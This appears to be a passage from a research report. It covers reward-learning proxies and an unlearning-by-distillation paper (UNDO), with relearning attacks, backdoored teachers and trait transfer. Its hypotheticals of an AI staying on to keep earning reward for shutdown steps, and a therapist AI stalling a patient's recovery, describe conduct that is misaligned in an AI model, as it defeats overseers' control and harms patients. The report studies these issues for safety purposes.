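Value carries over to the proxy easily here because the instrumental goal is one step from the terminal goal, so their values are almost the same, at 18.6 and 19.8 above the value of the common state. In the illustration, a β of just over 0.06 is enough to make the agent stay. The threshold is roughly ε + 1/M for small ε and large M, which explains the form of the theorem. For any degree of conflation, however small, the agent ends up with −1 once M is large enough and ε is small enough.

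Such a proxy could arise from a common way of learning rewards, in which developers show people pairs of short clips of behavior and ask which they prefer. The usual method treats each answer as a comparison of the rewards collected during the clips. If people also consider how promising the final situation is, the learned reward wrongly includes that promise. Marklund and colleagues show that with enough comparisons between single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward is exactly V plus a constant, the case β = 1. In the three-state example, the agent then stays at the instrumental goal whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε = 0.01.

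The general formula for the usual method has a small notational slip that leaves out the reward of a clip's last state. As written, two single steps from the same start would always score equally, and the method would learn nothing. The theorem holds if the formula includes that reward, as evidently intended. For longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

The best practical evidence comes from Atari games. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must use a ladder on the way to a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high as it went up the ladder, which fits the theory well. In Private Eye the agent moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. That case is less clear. The agent sometimes jumped and missed, and Marklund and colleagues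 think the learned reward function also rewarded near misses, which is a different fault.

Their other examples are hypothetical. An AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder might keep asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and never build up to longer periods, since a cured patient would leave and the reward would stop. A system whose user wants it to shut down might earn proxy reward for each step toward shutting down, which would give it a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps. This differs from the familiar argument that a system will resist shutdown because it needs to be running to achieve its goals.

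The general danger was already well known. A standard textbook by Sutton and Barto warns against rewarding subgoals, and in a much-cited boat-racing game an agent circled, hitting the same targets without finishing the lap. Marklund and colleagues add the claim that a slight error can be enough when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some valuable but unrewarding state is easy to revisit.

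But not every reward for progress is harmful. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to add such rewards without changing which behavior is best. Knox and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that measure how good an action is compared with the best one available. These also leave the best behavior unchanged if they are exact, but agents did poorly when the rewards were only approximate. The outcome depends heavily on the form of the error. Marklund and colleagues say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, and they prove the first theorem only for the three-state example. The theorem shows that a small error can be ruinous, but not how often this would happen in practice.

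The paper has no statement of contributions. Marklund is listed first, out of alphabetical order, and Marklund and Van Roy had proposed the underlying model of human choice in 2024, so the project seems to have grown out of their work. The paper analyzes policies through their stationary distributions, which is close to Infanger's doctoral research, but that doesn't establish who contributed the approach. Infanger presented the results in a talk in 2025. Van Roy included the three-state example in *Reward Learning* (December 2025), his lecture notes for a Stanford course.

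### Where Infanger works now

The public records of Infanger's position conflict, partly because they date from different times. Infanger's personal site lists the position as "independent researcher", but it was last updated on October 24, 2024, before the fellowship began, so it doesn't establish what Infanger does now.

In the slides for the 2025 talk, which are newer and also first-hand, Infanger (2025) gives "MATS 7 Extension, Stanford University" as an affiliation. The last slide reads "We are building a team at Stanford" and includes an invitation to join or fund the work. The June 2025 forum post on the unlearning paper lists Infanger under the user name alexinf, without an employer.

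Stanford University's profile page lists Infanger as a postdoctoral scholar in electrical engineering, one of Van Roy's departments. The biography on the page must be older than this title, since it describes Infanger as a second-year doctoral student working with Peter Glynn on models of randomly interacting agents. The later of the two publications listed is from 2020. Infanger finished the doctorate in 2022, and the personal site mentions no postdoctoral position in its account of the next two years. Infanger most likely took up the position in 2025 or later, to work with Van Roy.

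In a comment on the recruitment page, Infanger thanks Cloud for continued support "beyond MATS", which also suggests that the fellowship had ended. The conference version of the Stanford paper, which appeared in March 2026, lists Infanger under MATS alone, while Marklund and Van Roy appear under Stanford departments. This may be because MATS paid for Infanger's work on the paper, since authors often list the institution that supported a project even if they have since moved.

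A postdoctoral position at Stanford is therefore the best-supported answer for Infanger's role as of December 2026, but it is unconfirmed. The profile lists no start date or current supervisor, and no dated record is later than March 2026.

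## The unlearning paper: what the team found and what is disputed

Lee and colleagues, the MATS team that included Infanger, argue that training meant to remove a capability from a language model usually only hides it. They propose training a fresh network to copy the treated model's outputs, so that it learns the abilities the treated model still displays but not the hidden one.

Unlearning is training meant to remove a chosen capability from a model while keeping the rest. It typically uses a forget set, with examples of the unwanted capability, and a retain set, with examples of abilities to keep. A relearning test then finetunes the model (trains it a little further) on the removed material to see how fast the capability returns. Researchers compare the result with an oracle model, which is trained from scratch without the unwanted data. An oracle can learn the material too, so unlearning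 counts as robust if the treated model relearns it about as slowly as the oracle learns it. Robustness matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can finetune them.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If the teacher gives "mat" 70% and "floor" 20%, the student learns to match both numbers, whichever word actually came next. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical.

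### Same outputs, different weights

The team began with an idealized form of unlearning, in an experiment Infanger had piloted. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and an oracle of the same design on English alone. They aimed to remove the capability in Korean. In a second setting, with 300-million-parameter models, they aimed to keep addition and subtraction but remove multiplication and division. The problems included both equations and short stories about marbles and cookies.

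They then trained two students to match the oracle's outputs on all the data, including the Korean. One student started from the weights of the model that knew Korean, and the other from random weights. Both ended up almost indistinguishable from the oracle. The first student had therefore gone through unlearning with a perfect target, which no developer has in practice.

The relearning test ran for 500 steps, on about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic. The Korean text amounted to less than 1% of the original model's training data. The team tried ten learning rates, which set how far the weights move at each step, and plotted the attacker's best result at every stage. This is a severe test, and the team later pointed out that even the oracle reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division. The student that started from the old weights relearned quickly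 in both settings at every learning rate, while the one that started from random weights was about as slow as the oracle.

The two students had the same teacher, the same data and nearly the same outputs. They differed only in their starting weights, so the weights must have kept something that did not show in the outputs.

A made-up network with two weights, not taken from the paper, shows how this can happen. Its output is u × v × x for an input x. If u is 0, the output is always 0, so no test of the outputs can distinguish a network with v = 5 from one with v = 0.1. Suppose both are then trained to output 5 when x is 1, with one gradient step at a learning rate of 0.02 on half the squared error. The step adds 0.02 × 5 × v to u and does not change v. In the network with v = 5, u rises to 0.5 and the output to 2.5, halfway to the target. In the network with v = 0.1, u rises to 0.01 and the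 output to only 0.001.

The example also shows a limit of relearning tests. A v of 5 would speed up learning to output 3 just as it speeds up learning to output 5, so fast relearning does not prove that the weights stored that particular skill. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes a related point, using mathematical constructions to show that even a model that never saw the excluded data can, in some cases, recover in a single step. Relearning speed depends on how training moves the weights as well as on what they contain. A developer worried about attackers cares about the speed itself, though, and the two students relearned at very different speeds.

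### Distilling an unlearned model

Developers rarely have an oracle, so the team replaced it with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. They used three methods:

- Gradient Difference (GradDiff) raises the model's prediction error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set.
- Maximizing Entropy (MaxEnt) pushes predictions on the forget set toward equal probability for every token.
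- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activity on the forget set in a random direction.

Suppression takes little training. In 100 steps, MaxEnt raised the prediction loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.45, so the model's predictions on Korean were barely better than uniform guessing. In arithmetic, ten steps cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, but also cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%.

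A relearning test quickly undid the suppression. The team therefore distilled each suppressed model into a randomly initialized network of the same design, using the original pretraining data without labels, a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the suppressed models, and some relearned almost as slowly as the oracle.

The gain was smallest for RMU in arithmetic, where the suppression had worked poorly. That teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. The team also reported that the method failed on a small model trained on simple children's stories. They suppressed its ability to tell stories involving trees, but the distilled student was still vulnerable to relearning. A skill can be absent from a teacher's most likely answers but still affect the probabilities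 of its other answers, and the student learns from all of them.

### Damaging the weights by degrees

Distilling into a random network costs about as much as training a new model. The team's cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), uses a damaged copy of the suppressed model as the student. Each weight θ becomes

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise of the kind normally used to initialize a network, α sets the amount of damage and β scales the noise. For a weight of 0.5, with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.2, the result is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. With α and β both 1, nothing of the old weight remains, and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

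In the worked example, the noise contributes only 0.012, and the rest of the change is shrinkage. This fits the team's finding that α matters far more than β. UNDO can work even with β = 0, which is a little puzzling, because anyone could reverse pure shrinkage by dividing every weight by 1 − α. Shrinkage alone therefore erases nothing, so any real removal must happen afterwards, when distillation rebuilds the network from a weakened starting point.

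That repair continues until the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained skills or has gone through the pretraining data once. At α = 0.6, it took about 35% of the pretraining data in the language setting and 20% in arithmetic. Models that were damaged more needed more repair and relearned more slowly. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55.

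At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, but used 60–80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues give the same figures in the NeurIPS abstract.

UNDO probably saves less compute than it appears to, because the paper's comparison counts training steps. At each step of distillation, a teacher as large as the student must also process the text. By the usual rule of thumb, this adds about a third to the compute per step. If the steps are otherwise equal in size, UNDO uses roughly 80–107% of the compute that perfect filtering does, rather than 60–80%, and its main advantage is then that it needs fewer labels.

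UNDO also beat two methods designed to resist relearning, after both 40 and 500 steps of attack. Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) trains a model so that small changes to its weights make little difference, while RepNoise adds noise to its internal representations of the unwanted material. But both use far less compute than UNDO, so the comparison does not show which method gives the most protection for a given amount of compute.

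### A harder test on Gemma

In the most realistic experiment, the team tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They measured that knowledge with WMDP, and general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to seven kinds of relearning attack, but it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88 points. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability, so UNDO no longer had the clear lead it had in the smaller experiments.

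Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. Google had trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, but the team could distill on only 300 million, or 0.015% as many, so they had to use a mild α of 0.25. In their trials, MMLU accuracy recovered to 49% at that setting, compared with 55% for the original model. At α = 0.35 it reached only 37%. At α = 0.6, which had worked well on the small models, it was 25%, the same as random guessing.

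The explanation is plausible, since heavier damage also needed more repair in the small models, but it remains a hypothesis. If Gemma needed the same share of its corpus as the language model did, 35%, the repair would take 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what the team used. A large developer could afford that and would also have the original data, as the team notes. The Gemma experiment doesn't show whether the lead would return.

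### What does distillation add to filtering?

When the team announced the paper online, a commenter, apparently the unlearning researcher Fabien Roger, liked the idea but questioned how much it offered beyond data filtering. The commenter argued that a model treated with RMU produces noise when a text looks harmful and otherwise behaves normally, so it contains an implicit classifier for harmful text. Distilling the model would then have much the same effect as filtering the data with that classifier, and a developer could perhaps do better by training a classifier directly.

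The team replied that a student learns from the teacher's predictions, which can reveal unwanted knowledge even on harmless text. Suppose a company has data centers in two cities and the location of one is secret. A filter removes every sentence about the secret site but keeps one about the other. When the teacher reaches the city's name in that sentence, it gives some probability to both cities, and the student learns both. Suppressing the secret in the teacher prevents this. The team had seen something similar in a preliminary experiment, where a student recovered the unwanted skill even though the forget data had been filtered out of its distillation set. Filtering before distillation had worked in the English and Korean setting, where the two kinds of text are very different.

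They also argued that suppression is easier to adjust. A developer can try it many times, check the model's behavior and distill only when satisfied, whereas a filter's effects become clear only after a full training run. The critic was not persuaded, because shallow unlearning may look successful in conversation without producing noise on the pretraining text that matters.

The critic has the better argument about labels. A classifier can also learn from a small labeled sample and then sort the rest automatically, so the 0.01% figure is impressive only when compared with labeling an entire corpus. The leak is a stronger reason to prefer unlearning. How often it matters is an empirical question, and the team acknowledged that they had not tested whether an RMU-treated teacher differs meaningfully from the original on harmless text.

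The other complaint was about how much compute UNDO needs. The critic had hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1% of pretraining compute and called the results "underwhelming". UNDO needs around 30% to get even halfway from ordinary unlearning to perfect filtering. The team replied that readers should not take the exact percentages too seriously, since large labs may distill more efficiently and already distill many of their models. They suspected that their own distillation was slow partly because they had not tuned it, and that their pretrained models were undertrained, which would understate the compute pretraining takes. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* supports the team by describing distillation as taking less compute than the original pretraining and much less than reinforcement learning. It rates safety techniques based on distillation as mildly to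 moderately promising.

The two sides came to agree on some points. Both thought that damaging only the weights most involved in the unwanted skill could greatly reduce the compute the method needs. The critic also conceded that a light UNDO run, which needs little compute, could be a useful trial before a full distillation.

Another worry is that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge. The team responds that some details, such as the security arrangements of a particular data center, are hard to deduce, and that long reasoning about a dangerous subject is easier to notice than simple recall. They also expect a period when models are dangerous enough to need unlearning but can't yet reconstruct what they lost, though this last argument weakens as models improve.

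### Lee's pessimism and the later evidence

Lee has since drawn a broader conclusion, speaking personally and not for the team. Lee argues that networks do not store capabilities in separate compartments, so removing one means rebuilding structure that many others share. Robust unlearning after training may therefore always take a lot of compute, and the search for a clever algorithm may be misguided. Lee thinks robust removal requires substantial damage to the network, but that such damage is not enough by itself.

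Later experiments mostly fit this view. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that none of several existing methods stopped relearning attacks on the biology part of WMDP once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares RMU with removing individual tokens from the training data, using medicine as the unwanted subject and models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the knowledge after filtering as after RMU. The gap widened as models grew, which suggests that small experiments may make ordinary unlearning look better than it is.

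*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It describes an addition to existing unlearning methods that lowers the accuracy an attacker can recover. The benefit remained when the compared models had forgotten equally well before the attack, so stronger initial suppression does not fully explain it. This makes Lee's strongest claim look premature, though slower recovery still falls well short of the oracle's standard.

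Lee prefers either to use distillation, which companies already pay for, or to prepare for removal during pretraining. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) takes the second approach, along the lines of gradient routing. It cites earlier work in which confining knowledge to chosen weights still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful samples, whereas ordinary filtering fails in that case. The drawback is that developers must decide before training what they may want to remove.

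Lee also hopes distillation could help with a model that behaves well while concealing bad aims, because a fresh student would learn only the good behavior. Later evidence is less encouraging. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) studied teachers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made them refuse requests. Students trained on teacher-written text inherited little of the backdoor, but students trained on the teacher's full output probabilities, which UNDO and Unlearn-and-Distill both use, could inherit substantially more.

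*Beyond Owls* (2026) found that a student can acquire a teacher's capabilities even from filtered probabilities. The teacher had learned an arbitrary mathematical function, and the student saw only those of the teacher's 32 most likely next tokens that passed the filter. The student still learned part of the function, though how much varied among the three functions tested. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), teachers trained on school mathematics produced data containing only numbers, and students became better at mathematics as the amount of data grew. When the teacher was instructed to be evil, an automated judge rated 33.7% of students' answers unsafe, up from 2.0%.

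This last result complicates the team's account of the Gemma experiment. Their proposed fix is more distillation data, which might also transfer more of the unwanted capability. However, neither *Beyond Owls* nor the scaling experiment suppressed the teacher's skill first, so they do not show that a well-hidden capability would transfer in the same way.

The student's starting weights may be decisive. Lee cites research on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data. The research found that this happens only when the two start from the same weights, so a student with random starting weights would be safe from it. UNDO's student is a damaged copy of its teacher, and with the Gemma settings its starting weights were exactly three quarters of the teacher's. On this account, UNDO gives up some of the protection that makes Unlearn-and-Distill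 work.

None of these experiments tests UNDO on a larger model. A decisive experiment would use a model at least as large as Gemma, α near 0.6 and perhaps a third of the original pretraining data, and would first check that general ability returns. It would then compare UNDO with the critic's alternative, ordinary distillation on data filtered by a classifier trained on the same few labels. Both methods would get the same compute and the same relearning tests. A clear win for UNDO would mean that leaks through harmless text matter in practice and that suppressing the teacher is worthwhile. A tie would favor the simpler classifier. If neither method came close to an oracle without using nearly as much compute as retraining, that would strongly support Lee's pessimism.
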